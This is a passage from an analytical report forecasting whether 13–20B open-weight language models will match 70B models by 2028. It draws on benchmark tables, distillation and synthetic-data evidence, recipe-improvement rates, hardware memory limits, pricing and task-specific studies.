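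Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training, such as worked solutions or programming exercises. Comparing Meta's two releases of 2024 gives a rough idea of its value. The fine-tuning data for Llama 3, released in April, included over 10 million human-annotated examples. For Llama 3.1, released in July, Meta used over 25 million synthetic examples, and used its 405B model to improve the smaller ones. The base 8B model hardly changed between the two releases, and its MMLU score was identical. The table shows the post-trained models.

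| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.5 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| MATH | 29.1 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| HumanEval | 60.4 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 48.3 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 90.0 |

In three months, the 8B reached the April 70B's score in mathematics and came close in tool use. The 70B had also improved by July, but the 8B gained more on the last three tests, partly because the 70B had less room to improve on HumanEval and API-Bank. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, neither model's score changed much. Meta also changed other parts of the post-training, so synthetic data does not explain all of the gains.

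Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15B model trained largely on synthetic text, comes closest to repeating the Llama 2 result against a stronger 70B model. It came out in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, which tests both knowledge and reasoning, Phi-4 scores 71% in Epoch AI's table, against the 66.4% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 70B. The two scores come from different testers, and Phi-4 remained far behind the Llama 70B models in Li's test of obscure facts.

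### Distillation, pruning and reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can learn to imitate full solutions written by the large one, or to match its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token chosen. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews a case from January 2025, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

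| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B total, 37B active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14B model came within 3 points of the 32B on every test, but scores on AIME and GPQA fell quickly below that size. Distillation also takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

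Epoch AI calls the evidence from broader sets of benchmarks patchy, but concludes that distillation may reduce training computation severalfold. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so that sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learn from, yet in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

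This seems to contradict *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which found that compressed models usually have lower density than their originals. A compressed model with half the parameters and a lower density has less than half the original's effective size. The paper's compressed models included pruned as well as distilled ones. Pruning removes the layers or connections that seem to matter least from a finished model, then retrains the rest, often briefly. This saves most of the cost of training a small model from scratch, but it can produce a worse model.

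The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of a large model. DeepSeek trained fully pretrained Qwen models on examples of R1's reasoning, rather than shrinking R1 itself. Xiao's densities also exclude any gains from post-training. A distilled model can be less dense than its teacher but still better than another model of its own size, and the 2028 forecast requires only that it be better. For a 15B model in 2028, distillation from a much stronger teacher is more promising than cutting down a 70B model.

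In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own attempts. It tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Meta chose simpler methods for Llama 3 because it considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale, so most gains from reinforcement learning came after the two Llama models. Epoch AI argues that models need reinforcement learning to reason well in a wide range of settings, and that distillation cannot replace it entirely. Many of the gains also come with longer answers, which make a small model more expensive to use.

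### How fast recipes improve

Researchers usually measure recipe progress by how much less computation it takes to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pretraining computation needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares newer models and includes post-training, found rates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method behind these estimates as unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year from the prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

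To turn these rates into a forecast, suppose that a better recipe has the same effect as multiplying both the parameters and the data by a factor m. Effective computation then rises by m². For a 15B model to match a 70B, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula requires

0.139/mᵅ + 0.032/mᵝ = 0.113

The solution is m = 3.2, a gain of about 10.5 times in effective computation. The table repeats the calculation for the other sizes, starting in early December 2026.

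| Size of the small model | Gain needed | Match at threefold a year | Match at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 6.6 times | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| 15B | 10.5 times | January 2029 | December 2027 |
| 13B | 13 times | April 2029 | January 2028 |

At the slower rate, only the 20B model matches today's 70B models before the end of 2028, and the 15B model misses that deadline by a few weeks. Training the 15B model on 100 trillion tokens would reduce the gain it needs to sixfold and move its date to July 2028. That run would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3.1 70B. These dates are later than the Densing Law's, mainly because the law was fitted in years when developers were also giving small models far more data.

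However, training computation can fall by more than parameter count. Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5 72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the base versions have very similar scores. Much of the saving came from the sparse design, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Total parameters fell only 2.4-fold, or by half every six months, which is almost the same pace as in the Llama pair.

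*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* is less encouraging, because the best scores at fixed pretraining computation rose clearly only in mathematics and held steady on four of the other five tests. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which left post-training little to add, but well below them on mathematics and instruction-following. If that pattern holds, better post-training will keep raising a 15B model's mathematics scores, while its scores on knowledge-heavy tests will depend mostly on how much pretraining it gets. A 15B model would need 70 trillion tokens to match the pretraining computation of Llama 3.1 70B.

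But the study could easily have missed steady progress of the kind Ho and colleagues describe. It compared each period with the next, and most periods lasted three months. A threefold annual gain is only 1.3-fold in three months, which would move the limit very little. The test format also matters. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the four stable tests are multiple choice and a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, whereas in the mathematics test the model writes out its working.

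Written reasoning can raise scores considerably. The study puts the MMLU-Pro limit at 56% for a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, about what a 15B model needs for 11 trillion tokens. Phi-4, pretrained with slightly fewer operations, scored 71% in Epoch AI's table, where it could reason before answering.

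## How 13–20B models stand in late 2026

How much training recipes still need to improve depends on which 70B model is the target. On composite scores, 13–20B models passed the older 70B models around the end of 2024 and are now roughly level with the current 70B model. If a lab trained a 70B model with the best recipe, that model would probably still be well ahead of them.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

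Epoch AI's data on small open-weight models show how quickly this size class improved. The ratings in the last column below come from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LM Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | August 2023 | – | – | 1,145 |
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 33% | 54% | 1,201 |
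| Qwen2.5 14B | September 2024 | – | 63.7% | – |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 57.5% | 71% | 1,258 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | 48% | 74% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 60% | 77% | – |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | April 2025 | 68.9% | 76% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 62% | 74% | 1,330 |

Guessing gives 25% on GPQA Diamond, so Phi-3 Medium did only a little better than chance in April 2024. A year later, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. Part of that rise came from thinking tokens, which only the last four models in the table use. Despite its name, gpt-oss-20b has slightly more than 20 billion parameters (Epoch AI lists 22 billion), so it falls just outside the 13–20B class.

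The scores come from different testers. Epoch AI preferred results from Artificial Analysis and used developers' own figures, which tend to be slightly higher, only where it had nothing else. The difference can be large. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48% on GPQA Diamond here, while DeepSeek reported 59.1%. The 68.9% for Phi-4 Reasoning Plus probably comes from Microsoft, since the model has no Artificial Analysis index score in Epoch AI's data, and an outside test might have produced a lower score.

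With that caveat, 15B models competed well with larger ones in this period. When Phi-4 came out, it had the highest GPQA Diamond score in the data, which include models more than twice its size. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus took the lead again in April 2025 and kept it until July, when a 32B model from LG AI Research reached 74%.

### Passing the older 70B models

Those data leave out 70B models, but Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rates large and small models on one scale. Phi-4, released on December 12, 2024, is rated 131.0, above both Qwen2.5 72B (129.1), released twelve weeks earlier, and Llama 3.3 70B (127.4), released six days earlier. The index also shows how long each large model stayed ahead of the 13–20B models that Epoch AI has rated.

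| Large model | Release | Rating | First 13–20B model to pass it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | InternLM 20B (111.7) | 7 months |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | Phi-3 Medium (121.0) | 9 months |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | Phi-4 (131.0) | 8 months |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Phi-4 (131.0) | 3 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 127.4 | Phi-4 (131.0) | 6 days |

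Phi-4 passed the bottom three models on the same day, so their shorter delays do not show that progress sped up. The delays of seven to nine months for the first three are more useful. A reduction of about 3.5 times in seven months is one halving roughly every four months.

Phi-4's lead over the last two is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 125.3 to 132.4 for Phi-4 and from 122.9 to 130.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. Later results remove most of the doubt. Qwen3 14B beat Phi-4 on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro in April 2025. By August, gpt-oss-20b had a rating of 136.8, almost 8 points above Qwen2.5 72B and more than twice the lead of Llama 3.1 405B over Llama 3.1 70B. So 13–20B models had overtaken the older 70B models on general test scores by spring 2025, and possibly by December 2024. They still lagged on obscure facts, where Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B scored far below Llama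 3.3 70B in Li's test.

### How far home models trail the frontier

Epoch AI also compared models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models, open or closed. It allowed up to 28 billion parameters for a card with 24 GB of memory and up to 40 billion for a newer one with 32 GB. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines.

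| Measure | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 12 months but warns that benchmark tuning may hide a somewhat longer lag in real use. LM Arena votes fit that warning, especially for Microsoft's Phi models. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, far above the 31% of GPT-4's June 2023 version, yet its LM Arena rating of 1,258 is below GPT-4's 1,275. Phi-4 was only about three months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 60% in September 2024, but at least 18 months behind in LM Arena votes.

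Phi-3 Medium shows the same pattern. It beat Llama 3 8B, which has little more than half as many parameters, by 13 points on MMLU-Pro, but voters slightly preferred the Llama model. Votes are an imperfect measure too, because people reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones, although Epoch AI used ratings that adjust for style. Phi-4 was the model that passed the older 70B models, so that result may partly reflect skill at exams. In the vote-based ratings, home models were at least closing the gap with frontier models, gaining about 125 points a year while frontier models gained about 80.

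Epoch AI published the comparison in August 2025, and a rough check suggests that the lag was still near the short end a year later. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Luna rates 156.2 on Epoch AI's scale, a level the frontier first reached in February 2026 with GPT-5.3 Codex. That puts the 27B model about six months behind, but the estimate combines two different indexes and could easily be off by a few months.

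By then the strongest home models had 27 billion parameters or more, and no 13–20B model was competing for the lead.

### The scores of December 2026

Artificial Analysis tested MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B at the start of December and gave it 11 points on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. Nanbeige4.3-3B, with only 4.2 billion parameters, scores 15, the highest of any open-weight model below 20 billion. The table adds other models' scores on the same version, and Progress Index scores where Artificial Analysis gives them.

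| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index 5.0 | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35B | 3B | 25 | – |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2B | 4.2B | 15 | 281 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | 4B | 14 | 281 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.8B | 11 | – |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7B | 3.7B | 8 | 239 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30B | 30B | 6 | 267 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B (current 70B) | 74B | 9B | – | 269 |

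Size explains little of this ranking. Meta's dense Muse Glimmer has twice the parameters of MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B but scores about half as much. OpenBMB gave the 15B model so few active parameters that it is fast but not as strong as a model of its size could be.

The current 70B has a score only on the Progress Index, where Nanbeige4.3-3B leads it by 12 points, 281 to 269, with about an eighteenth of the parameters. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scores 263, 6 points behind the 70B. For scale, Artificial Analysis' scores for Qwen3.8 27B rise from 290 to 303 when a user switches its reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting. Nanbeige4.3-3B's lead is therefore real but modest, and some of it comes from long reasoning.

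Comparing MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B with the current 70B takes an estimate. Eleven entries for small models, counting separate reasoning settings, have both a Progress Index score and a score on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis used before version 5.0. The older scores appear in Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)*, a Japanese edition of its list of small models. A straight line fits the eleven pairs to within about 4 points:

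I = 0.32P − 64

Here I is the score on version 4.3.2 and P is the Progress Index score. The current 70B has a P of 269, so the line gives it an I of 22. Two models in the list also have scores on version 5.0, and both scored 11 points lower on it. K2 Horizon MoVA dropped from 25 to 14 and Muse Glimmer from 17 to 6. The same drop would put the current 70B at about 11, which is the 15B model's score.

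The tie could be off by 4 points or more in either direction. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is also missing from the Progress Index's list of the twelve best small models, where the lowest score is 246. If the list were up to date, the 15B model would be clearly behind the current 70B. But the list also lacks Qwen4 35B A3B, which would almost certainly make the top twelve, so it may be older than both models. Nanbeige4.3-3B is firmer evidence because it already matches the current 70B on a composite score with 4 billion parameters.

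### How good would a new dense 70B be?

Any estimate of how well a 70B model trained with the best recipe would perform has to start from models of other sizes. There are recent dense 70B models, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus 70B, but Apertus is not among the twelve best models with 40 to 150 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to what the best recipe can achieve.

The cleanest estimate of how scores rise with size comes from two Nanbeige models of the same generation. Nanbeige4.3-3B has 4.2 billion parameters and scores 281 on the Progress Index, while Nanbeige4.3-33B has 33 billion and scores 306. That is a gain of 25 points over about three doublings in size, or 8.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 1.1 doublings larger than the 33B model, would score 9 points higher, or 315.

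Qwen4 35B A3B suggests a somewhat higher figure. Reversing the two conversions above turns its 25 points on version 5.0 into about 312 on the Progress Index. Doubling its size would bring it to about 320, and a dense model would probably do better still, because Qwen4 35B A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

Size may also matter more than the Nanbeige pair suggests. K2 Horizon 7B leads K2 Horizon 3.7B by 24 points with less than twice the parameters. If that slope continued above 33 billion parameters, a 70B model would reach 334 points, almost level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Kimi 337 points, the highest score of any open-weight model on December 3. Returns usually diminish as models grow, though, and Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active, has only 323 points. In August, Qwen3.8 27B was just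 one point behind GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, although GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters.

Sparse models of about 120 billion parameters don't provide a useful upper limit for 13–20B models. Artificial Analysis gives the best of them, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 284 points, less than Qwen3.8 27B scores at medium effort.

A reasonable estimate for the best-recipe 70B is therefore about 320 (roughly 310 to 335). That corresponds to about 27 points on version 5.0, where the best model below 20 billion parameters scores 15 and MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores 11. Of the three targets, only this one is still far off.

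Much of that gap comes from which models labs have chosen to build. At Nanbeige's slope, a 15B model trained as well as the best-recipe 70B would score about 301, 19 points lower than that 70B. That would be 20 points above any current model under 20 billion parameters and more than 30 points above the current 70B. A lab could in principle train such a model today.

### The pace since August 2025

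The Densing Law's doubling time of 3.5 months comes from models released up to April 2025. Later releases allow a rougher check. Each comparison below pairs a larger model released in 2025 or 2026 with a later, smaller model that scores at least as high on the same version of the same index.

| Scale | Larger model and score | Smaller model and score | Reduction | Months between | Months per halving |
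|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, 24 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 24 | 3.7 times | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| Intelligence Index, June 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, 33 | Gemma 4 31B, 39 | 3.8 times | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Progress Index | gpt-oss-120b, 240 | K2 Horizon 7B, 263 | 16.7 times | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| Progress Index | gpt-oss-120b, 240 | Nanbeige4.3-3B, 281 | 28 times | 16 | 3.3 |
| Progress Index | Gemma 4 31B, 254 | Nanbeige4.3-3B, 281 | 7.4 times | 8.1 | 2.8 |

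For K2 Horizon 7B, the interval ends in late October 2026, when version 5.0 of the index replaced the version on which the model already had a score. The model was probably released earlier.

Only the first row compares models with equal scores, but the rate it implies is probably too slow. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning matched gpt-oss-120b in August 2026, four months after Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly the same size as Nemotron, had passed gpt-oss-120b. In the other rows, the smaller model outscored the larger one, so the number of parameters needed for an equal score may have halved faster than those rows show.

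Other features of these pairs make progress look too fast. The gpt-oss-120b model activates fewer parameters per token than K2 Horizon 7B, so the third row shows a large saving in memory but none in computation. Comparisons that start from a large sparse model can show almost any pace. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open-weight model of spring 2025 was a version of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and scores 22 on the April 2026 index. By March 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 24 with about 30 billion parameters, which implies that the parameter count needed for such a score halved every 2.6 months.

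The last row avoids that problem because it compares two dense models. But it starts from Gemma 4 31B, which was not the best model of its size in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the Intelligence Index of the time, against 39 for Gemma. Starting from the weaker model makes the later reduction look easier than it was.

A second method compares models of similar size from the same developer. On Epoch AI's scale, Google's models of about 30 billion parameters gained 11.6 points, from 130.8 for Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 to 142.4 for Gemma 4 31B in April 2026. That gain can be converted into doublings using Llama 3.1, whose 70B model scores 10.1 points higher than its 8B model, or 3.2 points per doubling in size. At that rate, and after allowing for the slightly larger size of the newer Gemma, capability per parameter doubled 3.4 times in 12.7 months, or once every 3.7 months. The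 Llama 2 models imply 4.6 points per doubling, which would make the doubling time 5.4 months.

These comparisons suggest a doubling time of about 3 to 6.5 months, with most near 3.5. They do not prove that the Densing Law itself has held up, because Xiao's team measured base models, while these scores also reflect better post-training and thinking tokens. Progress in base models could have slowed while those other gains made up for it. The forecast is about finished models, so the combined pace is the relevant one.

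Even the slowest rate would meet the later deadline. With one halving every 6.5 months from early December 2026, a 20B model would match the best-recipe 70B in late November 2027, a 15B model in February 2028 and a 13B model in March 2028. Such models could exist by these dates if a lab applies its best methods at those sizes.

### Will anyone build the model?

Labs released few 13–20B models in 2026. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open models, lists nine language models released between August 25 and September 5. One, Inclusion AI's LLaDA2.2-mini, has 16 billion parameters, two have 30 billion, and at least five have 125 billion or more. OpenBMB also released a 15B model in December. Alibaba made 14B versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but the Qwen models that now appear among the best small models have 27 or 36 billion parameters.

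Releases cluster at certain sizes partly because hardware memory comes in fixed amounts. NVIDIA (2026) designed Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, a model for voice assistants, game characters and robots, to run in as little as 4 GB and leave room for other programs. Models of around 30 billion parameters are aimed at high-end gaming cards. NVIDIA lists a single RTX 5090, with 32 GB, as enough for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 4-bit form. Models above 100 billion are aimed at data-centre chips. When gpt-oss-120b came out, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that could run on one H100 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

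Epoch AI's formula for memory use shows why 13–20B models fall between these sizes. A model needs memory for its parameters and for a cache of intermediate results from the text it has already processed. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter in 4-bit form, 6.6 GiB for a cache covering about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) The cache grows to 15 GiB for outputs of 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models produce. The formula gives these limits for common cards.

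| Card memory | Largest 4-bit model, 8,000 tokens | Largest 4-bit model, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 12.5B | None |
| 24 GB | 27B | 11B |
| 32 GB | 42B | 25B |

With short texts, a 13B model is slightly too large for the 16 GB card, while a 20B model fits on the 24 GB card with memory to spare. A developer aiming at the larger card may as well train a 27B model. With long texts, the limits drop to 11B and 25B, so there is again no obvious reason to train a 15B model, although a 20B model would fit comfortably on the 32 GB card.

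These limits are not strict, because Epoch AI assumed the same cache size for all models. Smaller models and some newer designs need less cache, so a 15B model can run on a 16 GB card or laptop if its cache is small enough. Many people own such machines and can't run models much larger than that, which is the best commercial reason to build models of this size.

People who rent models from a server have less reason to want a 13–20B model than people who run models at home. The blended price of input and output tokens depends more on active parameters and competition than on total size. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters but only 12 billion active, costs $0.11 per million tokens, while the dense Qwen3.8 27B costs $0.47. A dense 15B model would need more computation per token than Nemotron, so a hosting company could hardly sell it for less. Prices do not follow computation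 exactly, since Qwen3.6 35B A3B costs $0.56 with only 3 billion active parameters, but they favour large sparse models on servers.

The same economics explain why labs have abandoned dense 70B models. Eight companies still offer Llama 3.3 70B, at a median price of $0.66 (Artificial Analysis, *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B*). That is six times the price of the much stronger Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Some lab will probably release more 13–20B models before the end of 2028, since at least two labs did so in the last four months of 2026. It is less certain that one of the strongest labs will use its best training recipe at that size. A lab that already has a good 30B model could cheaply train a 15B one on its outputs, but it may see more demand for 4B or 9B models. A 9B model that matched today's 70B models would be just as useful to someone with a 16 GB laptop, but it would fall outside the forecast's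 13–20B range.

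## Does parity hold from one kind of task to the next?

The evidence for single kinds of task is less complete than the evidence for composite scores. None of the studies below tested the current 70B model, and many of their small models have 8 or 27 billion parameters rather than 13 to 20 billion. A match by an 8B model suggests that a 15B model trained equally well would do at least as well, but a match by a 27B model shows only that the task doesn't need 70 billion parameters.

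### Short mathematics and coding problems

Small models overtook the older 70B models by the widest margins in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B far outscored Llama 2 70B on MATH after post-training, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B later beat the stronger Llama 3.1 70B by 26 points. Part of the 14B model's lead comes from its long reasoning.

The evidence for coding is weaker. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B outscored Llama 2 70B but not Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3.6 27B has since beaten a 397B model on selected coding tests, but it is larger than the 13–20B models in the forecast.

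### Everyday chat queries

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025), the largest study of ordinary use, ran more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million queries. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection. Most of the others were mathematics and science questions from NaturalReasoning, and the rest came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Intelligence per watt, the share of queries a model gets right divided by the power the chip draws, rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

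The paper's main result is that small models can handle 88.7% of the queries. But this counts a query as handled if any one of the models got it right, and single models do less well. The limit of 20 billion also applies only to active parameters, so gpt-oss-120b counts as small.

| Model | WildChat | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 48.9% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 56.2% |
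| gpt-oss-20b | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1% | 69.7% | 77.9% | 56.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reference | 70.0% | 82.3% | 63.1% |

For WildChat, a language model compared each answer with Qwen3-235B's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model won or tied. A model as good as Qwen3-235B would score 50% or a little more, and gpt-oss-20b scored 77.3%. Qwen3-235B was the top-rated open model on LM Arena in August 2025, ahead of the older 70B models, so gpt-oss-20b has probably matched them in everyday chat. Qwen3 14B scored only 48.9%, slightly less than Qwen3 8B (50.2%).

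The judge may partly reward style. It rated gpt-oss-120b above GPT-5, 89.2% to 81.9%, although GPT-5 led by 8 to 18 points on the other three sets.

Qwen3 14B trailed Qwen3 32B by only 2.3 and 0.3 points on the two multiple-choice exams, but by 9.7 points on NaturalReasoning and 27.2 on chat, where a model has to write the whole answer. OpenAI's two models don't follow this pattern, since gpt-oss-20b beat the larger one on NaturalReasoning.

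Saad-Falcon and colleagues also sorted the queries by occupation. The percentages below are the shares that at least one small model solved.

| Subject | Share of chat queries | Chat queries solved | Reasoning queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design and media | 47.1% | 98.7% | 52.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 18.1% | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Natural and social science | 5.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
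| Education | 4.6% | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Business and finance | 3.9% | 97.8% | 55.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 1.8% | 98.1% | 66.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.2% | 98.9% | 40.8% |
| Legal services | 1.0% | 98.6% | 69.0% |

The chat column is weak evidence about any one model. If six models each had a 50% chance of winning or tying, independently of one another, at least one would win or tie on 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, of queries, which is the paper's overall figure for chat. Differences between subjects are clearer in the reasoning column, where engineering is far behind education. The rates themselves are doubtful, though, because the paper gives an overall rate of 63.0% in this breakdown and 88.3% elsewhere for the same set of questions.

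The paper's cost estimates give a better idea of what larger models add. They show how much a service would save by using a smaller model wherever one is good enough, instead of sending every query to Qwen3-235B. For chat queries, using models of up to 20 billion parameters saved 90.5% of the cost, and allowing models of up to 120 billion raised the saving only to 91.1%. For reasoning queries, allowing the larger models raised the saving from 73.3% to 86.7%, so they answered many questions that the smaller ones missed.

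In the paper, the best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, but the 2023 model, Mixtral 8x7B, had 47 billion parameters and the 2025 model, gpt-oss-120b, had 117 billion. The trend therefore doesn't measure how much the model size needed for a given success rate has fallen.

### Classification and extraction in specialist fields

In extraction tasks, a model reads a text and fills in a form. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models on about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. The models had to record details such as a tumour's type, location and grade. The score is the average of the results for each detail, and a score of 1 means a perfect match with the experts' annotations.

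| Size group | Models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 |
| 4B to 40B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B | 0.77 |
| 40B to 150B | Nemotron Super 49B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 4 Scout 109B | 0.77 |
| Over 150B | Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Maverick 402B, DeepSeek R1 685B | 0.78 |

Mistral Small 3.1 24B averaged 0.80 and Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.79, which is well within the margin of error. Three specialist medical models, two of them with 70 billion parameters, averaged only 0.73 as a group. The study has no model with 13 to 20 billion parameters, but that range falls between its 8B and 24B models, so a 15B model would probably do about as well.

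Larger models had little room to show an advantage. On melanoma reports, for example, the best model scored 0.81 against the experts' agreed answers, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.76 before they settled their differences. Each model's score also comes from the best of six prompting methods. Splitting the form into a series of smaller, linked questions improved results by about 13% over a plain instruction, so a hospital that skips this work may get worse results from any of these models.

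With fine-tuning, even a much smaller model can perform about as well as a 70B model. In the 2024 study *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 0.929 at marking medical terms on one dataset, and Llama 2 70B had a score of 0.931. An F1 score is high only when a model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

Size made more difference in an August 2026 study of ontologies, which are formal schemes of the concepts in a field and how they relate. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) tested 13 models on four ontologies from medicine and materials science. In term typing, the model assigns a term to the right class, and in taxonomy discovery it decides whether one class is a kind of another. The software used the same prompts for every model and supplied the ten most similar entries from the ontology each time. The table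 gives F1 scores, as percentages, for a materials ontology (MatWerk) and a biomedical one (OBI).

| Model | Term typing, MatWerk | Term typing, OBI | Taxonomy, MatWerk | Taxonomy, OBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 25.6 | 16.8 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1 | 19.7 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 36.6 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 39.4 | 27.8 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
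| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 36.8 | 36.1 |

The largest gain came between 9 and 27 billion parameters, mainly because the larger model rejected more wrong answers. MatWerk has 29 terms to classify. The percentages imply that Qwen3.5 9B proposed 126 classes, 28 of them correct, and that Qwen3.5 27B proposed 57, 25 of them correct. The sparse 122B model proposed 113, so it did worse on this task than the dense 27B.

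The term-typing result is fragile because it rests on so few terms. Qwen3.6 27B, a newer model of the same size, scored only at the level of the 9B. The taxonomy result is firmer, because it covers at least 351 pairs in each ontology and the 122B model beat both 27B models on all four ontologies. The study tested no 70B model and nothing between 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it can't show where a 15B model would fall in the jump between those two sizes.

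Medical extraction and ontology building probably differ because a pathology report usually includes the tumour's grade, whereas the list of ontology entries doesn't show which candidates to reject.

### Social reasoning

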